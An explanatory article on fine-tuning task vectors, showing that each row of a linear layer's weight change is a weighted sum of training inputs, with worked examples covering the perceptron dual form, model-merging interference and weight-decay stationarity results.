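# Fine-tuning updates as weighted sums of layer inputs: what task vectors reveal about the neurons of linear layers

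## Linear layers, gradients and task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights after fine-tuning and its weights before. Most of the weights in a modern network belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix. For each of these layers, the task vector is a matrix, written ΔW. If gradient descent produced ΔW, each row of ΔW is a weighted sum of the input vectors that the layer received during training. The idea goes back to 1960s work on the perceptron, an early learning machine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to it to combine fine-tuned models without their training data and to infer from weights alone what data a model had learned from.

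### Linear layers and their neurons

A vector is a list of numbers, called its coordinates. A linear layer turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx, where the matrix W is a grid of adjustable numbers called weights. Each output is the dot product of one row of W with x, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs might have a W with rows (2, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). For the input x = (1, 2, 3), the first output is 2·1 + 0·2 + 1·3 = 5 and the second is 1·1 − 1·2 + 0·3 = −1.

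A neuron is one output unit of such a layer, and its weights are one row of W. Neuron k has weights w_k and outputs y_k = w_k · x. This number is large when the input points in the same direction as the weights, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when they point in opposite directions. Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each output.

Linear layers stacked directly can do no more than a single linear layer, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by one. Designers therefore put a nonlinear function between them. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU in its first worked example for beginners.

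The transformer, used in today's language models and many image models, is a stack of blocks that process a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word) or image patch. Each block has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. Three linear layers turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. Comparisons between queries and keys determine how strongly positions interact (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*). Attention then combines the information in the values, and a fourth linear layer, the output projection, maps the result back to the original width.

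The MLP works on each position separately, with two more linear layers that bring the total to six matrices per block. In the usual arrangement, which *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023) describes, an up-projection produces a vector about four times as long as its input, ReLU or a similar function acts on that vector, and a down-projection returns it to the original length. Many newer models have seven matrices per block because their MLPs also contain a "gate" matrix, whose output scales the up-projection's output, as *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the vectors passing between blocks have 12,288 coordinates, so one neuron of a query layer has 12,288 weights and one up-projection has about 600 million.

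Researchers who interpret transformers often use "neuron" more narrowly, for a hidden unit between the two MLP matrices. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a "per-neuron view", and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) a similar "neuronic view", in which each such unit has a key, the weights applied to its input, and a value, the vector it contributes to the MLP's output. The key is a neuron of the up-projection in the sense used here. The value is a column of the down-projection, so it contains one weight from each of that layer's neurons. The wider sense also includes neurons in attention layers.

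### Loss, gradient descent and backpropagation

Training starts from a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. Suppose the two-neuron layer above is the last in its network and outputs (5, −1) when the desired output is (4, 1). If the loss is half the sum of squared differences, it equals ½(1² + 2²) = 2.5.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its own derivative:

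new weight = old weight − η × derivative,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a network had a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², then at w = 1 the loss would be 4 and the derivative −4. A learning rate of 0.1 would move w to 1.4 and bring the loss down to 2.56. Real training repeats such steps many times. Since a gradient over the whole dataset is expensive, each step normally uses a small random sample of examples, a mini-batch.

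A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation finds its derivative using the chain rule, working from the loss back towards the input and multiplying the derivatives of successive layers. For each example, a linear layer receives its input x on the forward pass and the output gradient g on the backward pass. The output gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, one per neuron. (Some papers call g the error signal; *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) uses "adjoint pre-activation".) In the example, g = (5 − 4, −1 − 1) = (1, −2), so slightly increasing the first neuron's output would raise the loss, and slightly increasing the second's would lower it twice as fast.

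### Some matrix vocabulary

The outer product of two vectors u and v, written uvᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is u_i times v_j. For u = (1, −2) and v = (1, 2, 3), its rows are (1, 2, 3) and (−2, −4, −6). Each row is a multiple of v.

The span of a set of vectors is all the vectors one can make by scaling and adding them. The span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) contains (4, −7, 0) but not (0, 0, 1). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of vectors whose span contains all its rows. The outer product above has rank 1. The matrix W with rows (2, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) has rank 2, since neither row is a multiple of the other.

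The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of outer products σuvᵀ. The vectors u have length one and are orthogonal to each other, as are the vectors v. The positive numbers σ, called singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has singular values 3 and 1, and its right singular vectors v are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It triples the length of an input in the first direction, preserves the length of one in the second, and sends (0, 0, 1) to zero. Dropping the terms with small σ leaves the best approximation of lower rank. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) found that keeping 3% of the terms in the ΔW matrices of an image model lowered mean accuracy over 20 tasks by only 1.5%.

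The Gram matrix of a matrix M is MᵀM, the table of dot products between M's columns. If M is the single row (1, 2), its Gram matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). For a weight change ΔW, the Gram matrix determines how far the layer's output moves on any input x, because the squared length of ΔWx equals xᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)x. If ΔW has the rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its Gram matrix has 9, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the input (1, 1, 0), the squared length of the output change is then 9 + 1 = 10.

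### Fine-tuning and task arithmetic

Developers first train a large model on broad data to get a pretrained model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, usually with a low learning rate and for relatively few steps, and produces an expert model. The task vector is the expert's weights minus the pretrained weights. It can be written as one long list of numbers for the whole model, or layer by layer as a set of matrices ΔW, which Crisostomi calls task matrices. In *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report that adding only the linear layers' task vectors to a pretrained model makes it perform about as well as the full expert.

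In December 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts these differences. Adding the task vectors of several experts to the pretrained weights, usually after scaling the sum by a factor chosen on held-out data, produced one model that performed better on all the tasks. Subtracting a task vector suppressed the model's ability on that task and left most other abilities in place. When task A is to B as C is to D, combining the task vectors for A, B and C could improve performance on D without any data from D.

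Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, repeated the additions and subtractions on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. They used eight image-classification tasks, including recognizing car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. On the smallest CLIP model they tested, adding all eight task vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Subtracting one task vector at a time lowered average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 48.4% to 24.0%, while accuracy on the control task, the general photograph collection ImageNet, fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%.

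No one had a good explanation for why this worked. One conjecture was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's output changes in proportion to the weight change, so the effects of two task vectors would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing each CLIP model with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights and adding the same eight task vectors. Accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the real network, so the linear part alone could not account for the result.

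They proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement: each task vector changes the network's output only on inputs from its own task. Pretraining seems to bring this about, since they did not find it in networks that started from random weights. The condition explains little, however, because by their own account it is equivalent to task arithmetic working. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that it describes the desired outcome without identifying the cause. Liu and Yin's group suggests that a pretrained model devotes separate internal features to separate tasks. That would be a sufficient cause, but they concede that it rarely holds in practice.

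Task arithmetic appears to require models with a common starting point. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) links the method's success to experts that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and remain in the same low-loss region around it.

### Interference

The trouble with adding task vectors is visible in a single layer. Let experts A and B have the weight changes ΔW_A and ΔW_B. On an input x from task A, the layer of the summed model puts out

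(W + ΔW_A + ΔW_B)x = Wx + ΔW_A x + ΔW_B x.

Expert A alone would produce the first two terms. The third is a disturbance from B, which is zero only if x is orthogonal to every row of ΔW_B. Suppose a neuron's weights changed by (2, 0, 0) in expert A and by (0, −3, 0) in expert B. On the input (1, 1, 0), expert A raises the neuron's output by 2, but the summed model lowers it by 1. On (1, 0, 0), both raise it by 2. Multiplying the summed updates by a factor below one shrinks the disturbance but also weakens A's contribution.

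Cheng and colleagues measure this disturbance, called interference, for one layer and one task as the average squared distance between the merged layer's output and the expert's output over that task's inputs. A deviation in an early layer also changes the inputs of every later layer, so deviations can compound.

The performance lost by summing task vectors tends to grow with the number of tasks. According to the review in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), pairs of task vectors in the original 2022 experiments kept 98.9% of the experts' performance and all eight together kept 91.2%, whereas one model trained jointly on the eight tasks kept 99.4%. The same review explains that a well-known curve from those experiments rises as task vectors are added because it averages performance over all the tasks, including those whose vectors are not yet in the sum,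 and the model covers more of them with each addition. Smaller models lose more. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that summing eight task vectors preserved 88.8% of the experts' accuracy on the largest CLIP model they tested and 76.5% on the smallest. Crisostomi tested up to 20 tasks on that smallest model.

| Average accuracy (Crisostomi) | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
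| Task arithmetic | 70.8% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Separate experts | 92.8% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because their task sets differ, but at 20 tasks the summed model keeps only about 4 of the 35 points gained by fine-tuning on each task separately.

The choice of tasks and test inputs also matters. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far a merged language model's next-token predictions depart from the sum of two task vectors' separate effects, a slightly different measure from that of Cheng and colleagues. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the departure was larger for code and safety than for code and mathematics, by 6.0 percentage points on programming prompts and 7.6 on general instructions. On mathematics prompts, the difference was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero.

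The single-layer formula gives a reason to expect such dependence, since the disturbance ΔW_B x is the product of a weight change and an input. Predicting or reducing the disturbance therefore requires some knowledge of each task's inputs, but people who download expert models from public collections usually have only the weights. Whether the weights can substitute for the data depends on what information ΔW contains about the data that produced it and about each neuron.

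## From the perceptron to deep networks, 1964 to 2022: the exact sum

The chain rule implies that each row of ΔW is a weighted sum of training inputs. The derivation takes a few lines and is exact for plain gradient descent.

### Deriving the sum

Take one training sample, and let x be its input to the layer. Neuron k outputs y_k = W_k1 x_1 + W_k2 x_2 + …, so a small increase in the weight W_kj raises y_k by x_j times as much and leaves the other neurons' outputs unchanged. The loss in turn changes at the rate g_k as y_k changes. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

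derivative of the loss with respect to W_kj = g_k x_j.

Arranged as a matrix, these derivatives are the outer product gxᵀ. One step of gradient descent on the sample therefore changes the weights by −η gxᵀ, and every row of that change is a multiple of x. Later steps add changes of the same kind, so the total over a training run is

ΔW = −Σ_n η_n g_n x_nᵀ,

where n counts every sample at every step. For neuron k, this means

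Δw_k = Σ_n β_(k,n) x_n, with β_(k,n) = −η_n g_(k,n).

All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so their updates differ only in the coefficients β. If each step averages the gradient over a mini-batch of B samples, every coefficient has an extra factor of 1/B. A sample used ten times in training contributes ten terms, usually with different input vectors because the earlier layers change between uses. In a transformer, the layer receives a separate input at each token position, so one pass over a text of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 terms.

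The nonlinear functions elsewhere in the network affect the values of x_n and g_n but not the form of the sum. The derivation requires each step to equal the learning rate times the gradient, so it does not cover optimisers such as Adam that rescale each weight's step separately.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose a layer with three inputs and two neurons trains on the samples x1 = (1, 0, 1) and x2 = (0, 1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. The output gradients are g1 = (−2, 1) and g2 = (1, 0).

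Neuron 1 has the coefficients −0.1 × (−2) = 0.2 and −0.1 × 1 = −0.1. Its weights change by

0.2·(1, 0, 1) − 0.1·(0, 1, 1) = (0.2, −0.1, 0.1).

Neuron 2 has the coefficients −0.1 and 0, so its weights change by −0.1·(1, 0, 1) = (−0.1, 0, −0.1).

On a new input x, a neuron's output changes by the dot product of its weight change Δw_k with x. Because Δw_k is a weighted sum of the layer inputs x_n, this equals the sum of the dot products x_n · x, each multiplied by its coefficient. On (1, 0, 0), for example, neuron 1's output changes by 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.2.

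| New input x | x1 · x | x2 · x | Change in neuron 1's output | Change in neuron 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input in the middle row is x2. The term from x2 lowers neuron 1's output by 0.2, but x1 overlaps with x2 in the third coordinate, so the term from x1 raises the output by 0.2. The two terms cancel, and neuron 1 responds to x2 as it did before training. The input in the last row is orthogonal to both x1 and x2, so training on them doesn't change the layer's output for it.

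### The perceptron's dual form

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 is a single neuron that assigns an input x to the class +1 or −1 according to the sign of w · x. Its weights start at zero, and whenever it misclassifies an example x_n with correct label t_n, training adds t_n x_n to them. This is plain gradient descent with η = 1 on a loss whose output gradient is −t_n after a mistake and 0 otherwise.

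Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with label +1 and (1, 1) with label −1, and a dot product of zero counts as a mistake. Cycling through them, the rule makes three corrections on the first example and two on the second. It then stops at the weights 3·(1, 0) − 2·(1, 1) = (1, −2), which classify both correctly. Each coefficient is the example's label times the number of corrections made on that example.

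The *Kernel Methods* chapter of A Course in Machine Learning proves the general result that the perceptron's weight vector always lies in the span of the training examples, and calls it the perceptron representer theorem. The proof is by induction. The initial zero vector lies in the span, and each correction adds a multiple of an example, so the weights stay in the span.

It follows that w · x = Σ_n α_n (x_n · x), where α_n is the coefficient of example n. One can therefore run a perceptron without storing w, by keeping the examples and their coefficients and taking the dot product of each new input with every example. This is the dual form, and the version that stores w is the primal form. In the dual form, each training example contributes one term to the sum used to classify the new input.

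The dual view goes back to *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964). They proved that the perceptron is a special case of a method that builds classifiers from "potential functions", now usually called kernels. A kernel K(x_n, x) measures how similar two inputs are, and for the perceptron it is the dot product. Their theorems on when the method converges therefore also covered the perceptron.

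For decades, researchers used the dual form mainly to save computation. Replacing x_n · x with the kernel (1 + x_n · x)² has the same effect as expanding every input to include all products of pairs of its coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, the expanded vectors would have about a million entries, but the kernel needs only one ordinary dot product. The support vector machine, a classifier from the early 1990s, made this technique popular. Its weights are also a weighted sum of training examples, but here the sum comes from minimising an objective that penalises large weights, and it holds at the minimum regardless of the steps taken to get there.

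### Attention over stored inputs

Deep networks consist largely of linear layers trained by gradient descent, so the dual form applies to each of these layers. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) wrote it out for weight matrices and computed it for trained networks. They state that none of the mathematics is new, but that no one had studied deep networks this way before, probably because of the computing resources it requires.

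They combine the learning rate and output gradient into one vector, e_n = −η_n g_n, which they call the error signal. (Elsewhere that term often means g alone.) If W₀ is the layer's initial weight matrix, its output after training is

W₀x + Σ_n (x_n · x) e_n.

This has the form of the attention operation in a transformer. The new input x acts as the query, the stored training inputs x_n as keys and the error signals e_n as values. The attention weights are the dot products of the query with each key, and the change in the layer's output is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. In the two-input example, the query (1, 0, 0) has attention weights 1 and 0, so the change in the output is the first value, (0.2, −0.1). The weights here can be negative and have any total, whereas transformers normally apply a function called softmax that makes them positive and makes them sum to one.

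The equality is exact for each layer. For an entire network, the closest result that Irie and colleagues cite is one by Domingos from 2020, which holds only approximately.

Other researchers have mostly used the equivalence in the opposite direction, replacing attention with a fixed-size weight matrix to save memory and time. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used it this way to explain how language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. Without the softmax, attention to the examples has the same effect as adding a sum of outer products to a weight matrix. The paper compared this update with real fine-tuning on six classification tasks. Given examples in the prompt, two models correctly answered 86% and 89% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. The changes in the attention layers' outputs were less alike,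 with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored about 0. The analogy therefore explains at most part of the behaviour, and it requires removing the softmax, which the real models use.

### Orthogonal inputs, lost coefficients and forgetting

Irie and colleagues draw several consequences from the formula. If x is orthogonal to every training input, all the attention weights are zero and the layer returns W₀x, as it would have before training. The last row of the example table shows this. Another example, for a layer that takes images directly as input, would be an image whose only bright pixels were black in every training image. In practice, exact orthogonality may be impossible. Once there are at least as many training inputs as coordinates, the training inputs can span the whole space, and then only the zero vector is orthogonal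 to all of them.

The formula nevertheless explains more about the interference between merged experts than ΔW alone does. The disturbance ΔW_B x equals Σ_n (x_n · x) e_n, summed over expert B's training inputs. A training input contributes only if it overlaps with x and had a non-zero output gradient. Low overlap between two tasks' inputs therefore keeps the disturbance small, but it can also be small when the overlap is high, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

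The decomposition is also not unique. The singular value decomposition writes the same ΔW with no more terms than its rank, and its vectors need not resemble any training input. Even a complete list of the inputs may not determine the coefficients. If the earlier example had a third input x3 = x1 + x2 = (1, 1, 2) with a zero gradient, the change in neuron 1 would still be (0.2, −0.1, 0.1), which equals both 0.2·x1 − 0.1·x2 and 0.3·x1 − 0.1·x3. Only the training record shows that training produced the first sum. This ambiguity is unavoidable when a layer has more training inputs than input coordinates. A few dozen pages of text would supply that many inputs to a GPT-3 query layer.

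Their boldest remark is that nothing is forgotten. The dual form stores every input and error signal from training, and the only limit is how well attention retrieves them. The order of the stored pairs does not affect the sum, although the vectors depend on when in training they were produced. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare this with evidence that human forgetting is often a failure to find a memory that still exists. They also describe linear layers as retaining information about all training inputs.

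That is true of the stored record but not generally of the weight matrix. Suppose the layer in the example receives x1 again and the output gradient is now (2, −1), the opposite of the first one. The two terms cancel, leaving ΔW as if training had never included x1. Irie and colleagues themselves describe training as lossy compression into a matrix of fixed size, and someone with only the weights has only the compressed version.

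### Experiments with recorded training inputs

To see which training inputs a network draws on, Irie and colleagues recorded every input to every linear layer during training. Their first network classified small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had three linear layers, with 800 units in each of the two hidden layers. Training took 3,000 steps with 128 images each, so they stored 384,000 inputs for each layer. The network reached 97% accuracy on test images.

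For each test image and layer, they computed dot products with all the stored inputs and added them up by digit. They then checked whether the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer. For one image of a 6, some training images of a 0 scored as high as any of the 6s, but the 6s had the largest total. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Layer (Irie and colleagues) | Correct answers: top digit matches the answer | Wrong answers: top digit matches the answer | Wrong answers: top digit matches the true digit |
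|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

By chance, matches would occur about 10% of the time. When the network was wrong, its stored inputs matched the wrong answer it gave far more often than the correct one, especially in the last layer. This suggests that the totals reflect something about how the network reached its answer.

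The 75.1% in the first row is weaker evidence because the inputs to the first layer are the images themselves, so training had no effect on their dot products. The figure mainly shows that images of the same digit resemble each other. The totals also omit half of the formula, since they include how strongly each stored input matches but not the error signal it contributes. When the researchers multiplied each match by the length of its error signal, they found no consistent pattern, perhaps because the length does not show whether the signal raises or lowers an output.

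In another experiment, a network learned MNIST together with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with the same size and ten output labels. It reached 97% accuracy on digits and 87% on clothing. For a test image of an ankle boot (label 9), the closest matches in the first layer were almost all clothing. In the last layer, the top three included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. By that layer, the network had evidently placed inputs with the same label near each other, even when they came from different datasets.

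A third network was trained on the digits and then on the clothing, for 3,000 steps each. It reached 85% on the clothing, but its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the formula describes it precisely. Each layer's final weights are the initial weights plus a sum over digits plus a sum over clothing. Deleting the clothing terms from every layer would restore the earlier network and its 97% exactly. An ordinary network keeps those terms, so a test digit also retrieves error signals from clothing. For example, the network classified a clear 1 as a 3, the label for dresses in the clothing set. The first layer matched the image strongly with both 1s and dresses, and by the last layer the dresses had the largest total.

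The remaining experiments used an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. For a passage about a warship containing the words "Her principal role", the three closest matches in the Wikipedia training text also came from pages about warships, with "main", "secondary" and "primary" in the same position. A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with a similar structure was not among the top matches. In a letter-by-letter model trained on *Aesop's Fables*, a passage about a wolf running as fast as its legs would carry it matched one about a hare running as fast as it could. Other matches depended on spelling, such as "a little distance" with "a single day". The researchers selected these examples and report no measure of how typical they are.

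The researchers acknowledge several limits. The method needs a record of the training run, so it cannot analyse a model that someone else has already trained. It shows which training inputs a layer combines, but not how the combination becomes a meaningful answer. For one correctly classified sandal, even the largest total belonged to the wrong class.

Storage is the other obstacle. They estimate that the inputs to one self-attention layer of GPT-3 over its 300 billion training tokens would take up 14 petabytes. A lab that can reproduce its training run exactly could avoid this by training twice and keeping only summary figures from the second run. Fine-tuning needs much less space, since by the same arithmetic a run of 10 million tokens would produce about half a terabyte per layer.

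### A second route, through weight decay

A different weighted sum can be computed from just the finished network and its training set, without a record of training. This works if training used weight decay and continued until the weights settled.

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the average loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's strength. The gradient of the penalty is λW. At a stationary point, where the total gradient is zero and gradient descent no longer moves the weights,

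λW + (1/n) Σ_i g_i x_iᵀ = 0, and so W = −(1/nλ) Σ_i g_i x_iᵀ.

Here n is the number of training samples, and each sample appears once, with its input and output gradient in the finished network. The penalty shrinks every weight towards zero, and the weights stay away from zero only because the gradients from the samples still counteract it.

In a simple example, a layer has a single weight w and one training input, 2, whose desired output is 3. The loss is half the squared error, and λ = 1. The total gradient, 2(2w − 3) + w, is zero at w = 1.2. The output is then 2.4 and the output gradient is −0.6, so the formula gives −(−0.6) × 2 = 1.2, which matches w.

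A sample that the network eventually fits perfectly has a zero output gradient, so its coefficient in this sum is zero, even though the sample keeps its term in the first sum if it moved the weights early in training.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, used this sum to trace predictions to training examples. They applied it to a network's last linear layer, whose inputs f_i are the features that the earlier layers compute for sample i. Since they write the penalty as λ‖W‖², without the half, each sample has the coefficient vector α_i = −g_i/(2λn). The class scores for a test input with features f are then Σ_i α_i (f_i · f). A training example has a large effect on a class's score if its features resemble those of the test input and its coefficient for that class is large. In one case, a network had mistaken an antelope for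 a deer, and the training examples that lowered the antelope score most were photographs that showed antelopes with other animals but were labeled only as the other animal.

The formula holds only if the last layer is very close to a stationary point, and ordinary training rarely gets that close. Yeh and colleagues therefore retrain this layer with a more precise method. If the original model was trained without weight decay, they train the layer to reproduce that model's outputs, with a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, retraining took less than a minute, and the weighted sums had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's outputs.

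That result confirms the algebra and the optimisation, but not that the same examples shaped the original weights, which came from a different procedure. A more practical test used photographs of cars and horses, 40% of them mislabelled. Checking the photographs in order of coefficient, largest first, found about as many errors as an established method based on influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example. Correcting those errors and retraining the model also gave the highest test accuracy of the methods compared.

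Four years later, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, criticised the reliance on last layers. Different examples share many features in those layers, so their contributions tend to be large but opposite in sign, and cancel out. A large term is therefore weak evidence of what would happen without that example. In a news classifier, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

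They also used TracIn, a related gradient-based score, to find the examples that most supported a prediction, then removed those examples and retrained the model. The probability of the correct class fell by 0.077 on average when the scores came from the first layer and by 0.016 when they came from the last layer. They caution that the result may not hold for models in which only the last layer is fine-tuned or for models that generate text.

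### The Features at Convergence Theorem

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) applies the stationarity condition to any weight matrix that affects the network only by multiplying the layer's input. It states the result for WᵀW, the Gram matrix of the full weights.

The proof takes two steps. First, multiply the condition λW + (1/n) Σ_i g_i x_iᵀ = 0 on the left by Wᵀ. Then use the chain rule, by which Wᵀg_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Writing r_i for this input gradient gives

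WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_i r_i x_iᵀ.

In the single-weight example, the input gradient is 1.2 × (−0.6) = −0.72, and the right-hand side is 0.72 × 2 = 1.44, which is 1.2². Multiplying by W on the other side gives a matching formula for WWᵀ, the table of dot products between neurons.

The theorem was meant as an alternative to the Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture that WᵀW is proportional to a power of a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs. The conjecture fits many trained networks but has no proof. To compare the two, the researchers trained five-layer ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. After training, the two sides of the theorem's equation generally correlated more strongly than the two sides of the conjecture's.

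The equation must hold at a stationary point, so these tests measure how close real training comes to such a point. On CIFAR-10 the correlation stayed low for most of training and rose sharply to nearly 1 at the end. The researchers also constructed a small dataset on which the two predictions differ. After a million training steps, the theorem's prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the actual WᵀW, while the conjecture's was below 0.068.

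### Why the second sum does not give the fine-tuning change

The second sum equals the whole matrix W, including everything the layer learned before fine-tuning. In the single-weight example, suppose the pretrained weight was 1. Fine-tuning moved it by 0.2, but the formula gives 1.2, and it would give 1.2 for any other starting weight.

This is because each step of gradient descent with weight decay multiplies the current weights by (1 − ηλ) before adding the new term from the data. After T steps with a constant learning rate, the starting weights have shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)ᵀ (T is an exponent here), and older terms have shrunk more than recent ones. The sum over the training set accounts for W only when the starting weights have shrunk to zero. This shrinkage also limits how many terms matter at once, and *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022)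 studies how mini-batch training with weight decay favours low-rank weight matrices.

Fine-tuning typically stops long before that point. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, λ = 0.1 and 2,000 steps, the layer would keep 99.8% of its pretrained weights. The stationarity condition would then be far from holding for the fine-tuning data alone, because those samples cannot account for weights that came from pretraining. If both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model were at stationary points of their own training, ΔW would be the difference between two sums, one of them over the pretraining data.

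Results derived this way therefore apply to full weight matrices. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025), for example, uses stationarity under weight decay to analyse merged networks, and its proof involves orthogonal activations on inputs from different tasks. Standard weight decay penalises the distance from zero. If fine-tuning instead penalised the distance from the pretrained weights, (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖², and ran to a stationary point, the same algebra would give ΔW, because λΔW would replace λW in the stationarity condition.

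## 2021 to 2024: reading the update neuron by neuron

Ordinary fine-tuning stops long before a stationary point, so the sum over training steps is the one that describes ΔW. For neuron k, it gives the change in the response to any new input x:

Δw_k · x = Σ_n β_(k,n) (x_n · x).

The change in a neuron's output for an input x is a sum over the training inputs, where each training input x_n contributes its coefficient times its dot product with x. The coefficient is the same for every x, while the dot product depends on how similar x is to x_n. Dot products also grow with the length of the vectors, so a long training input can contribute more than a shorter one whose direction is closer to that of x.

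### Signs, inactive neurons and shared inputs

Because β_(k,n) = −η_n g_(k,n), a coefficient is positive when raising neuron k's output would have lowered the loss on input n. Gradient descent then added a positive multiple of x_n to the neuron's weights, which raises its output on inputs that have a positive dot product with x_n. A negative coefficient lowers the output on those inputs. Both effects reverse for inputs whose dot product with x_n is negative.

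The coefficient on x_n is a correction to the neuron's output, and its size depends on the state of the rest of the network at the time. A positive coefficient is therefore not evidence that the neuron detects inputs like x_n. For example, if a neuron in a query layer outputs −5 on some input and −4 would have been better, its coefficient is positive, but its output may well stay negative after training.

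In an MLP's up-projection, many inputs contribute nothing to a given neuron's update. If a ReLU follows the layer and y_k is negative, the ReLU outputs zero. A small change in y_k doesn't change that output or the loss, so the output gradient and the coefficient are both zero. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −2, 0) outputs 1 on (1, 0, 1) and −2 on (0, 1, 1), so one gradient step on these two inputs can change its weights only by a multiple of (1, 0, 1), whatever the loss.

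Smoother functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, have small but mostly non-zero slopes below zero, so inactive neurons still receive small contributions. In MLPs with a gate, the gate's value multiplies the gradient that reaches the up-projection, so a value near zero has much the same effect as an inactive ReLU. The query, key and value layers of attention have no comparable activation function or gate.

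Because the neurons of a layer share their inputs, one can write the whole update as a product of two matrices. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and B is the matrix of coefficients, with one row per neuron, then

ΔW = BX.

In a layer with 4,096 neurons, each training input therefore appears 4,096 times with different multipliers.

### What ΔW alone cannot reveal

Someone with only the weights knows the product BX but not B or X. For any invertible matrix M, (BM⁻¹)(MX) equals BX, so the inputs MX with the coefficients BM⁻¹ explain the weights equally well.

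In the earlier two-input example, the inputs were x1 = (1, 0, 1) and x2 = (0, 1, 1). Neuron 1 changed by 0.2·x1 − 0.1·x2 and neuron 2 by −0.1·x1. The sum and difference of the inputs, (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), can produce the same changes, with coefficients 0.05 and 0.15 for neuron 1 and −0.05 and −0.05 for neuron 2. In the real training run x2 had no effect on neuron 2, whereas in this alternative both inputs affect it. Looking at more neurons would not show which pair of inputs was used, because the same replacement works for every neuron.

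The rows of ΔW have the same span under every such replacement, and that span lies inside the input span. Cheng and colleagues rely on this weaker fact when they describe a task vector as an approximate linear subspace of the layer's inputs. The rows can span only part of the input span, for instance when contributions cancel or the layer has fewer neurons than training inputs.

Training inputs are easiest to recover from ΔW when there is only one. ΔW is then a single outer product of g and x, which determines the line along which x lies but not its length or sign, since doubling x and halving g, or negating both, gives the same matrix. With more inputs, recovering each one requires further assumptions, such as that they all come from a known list of candidates.

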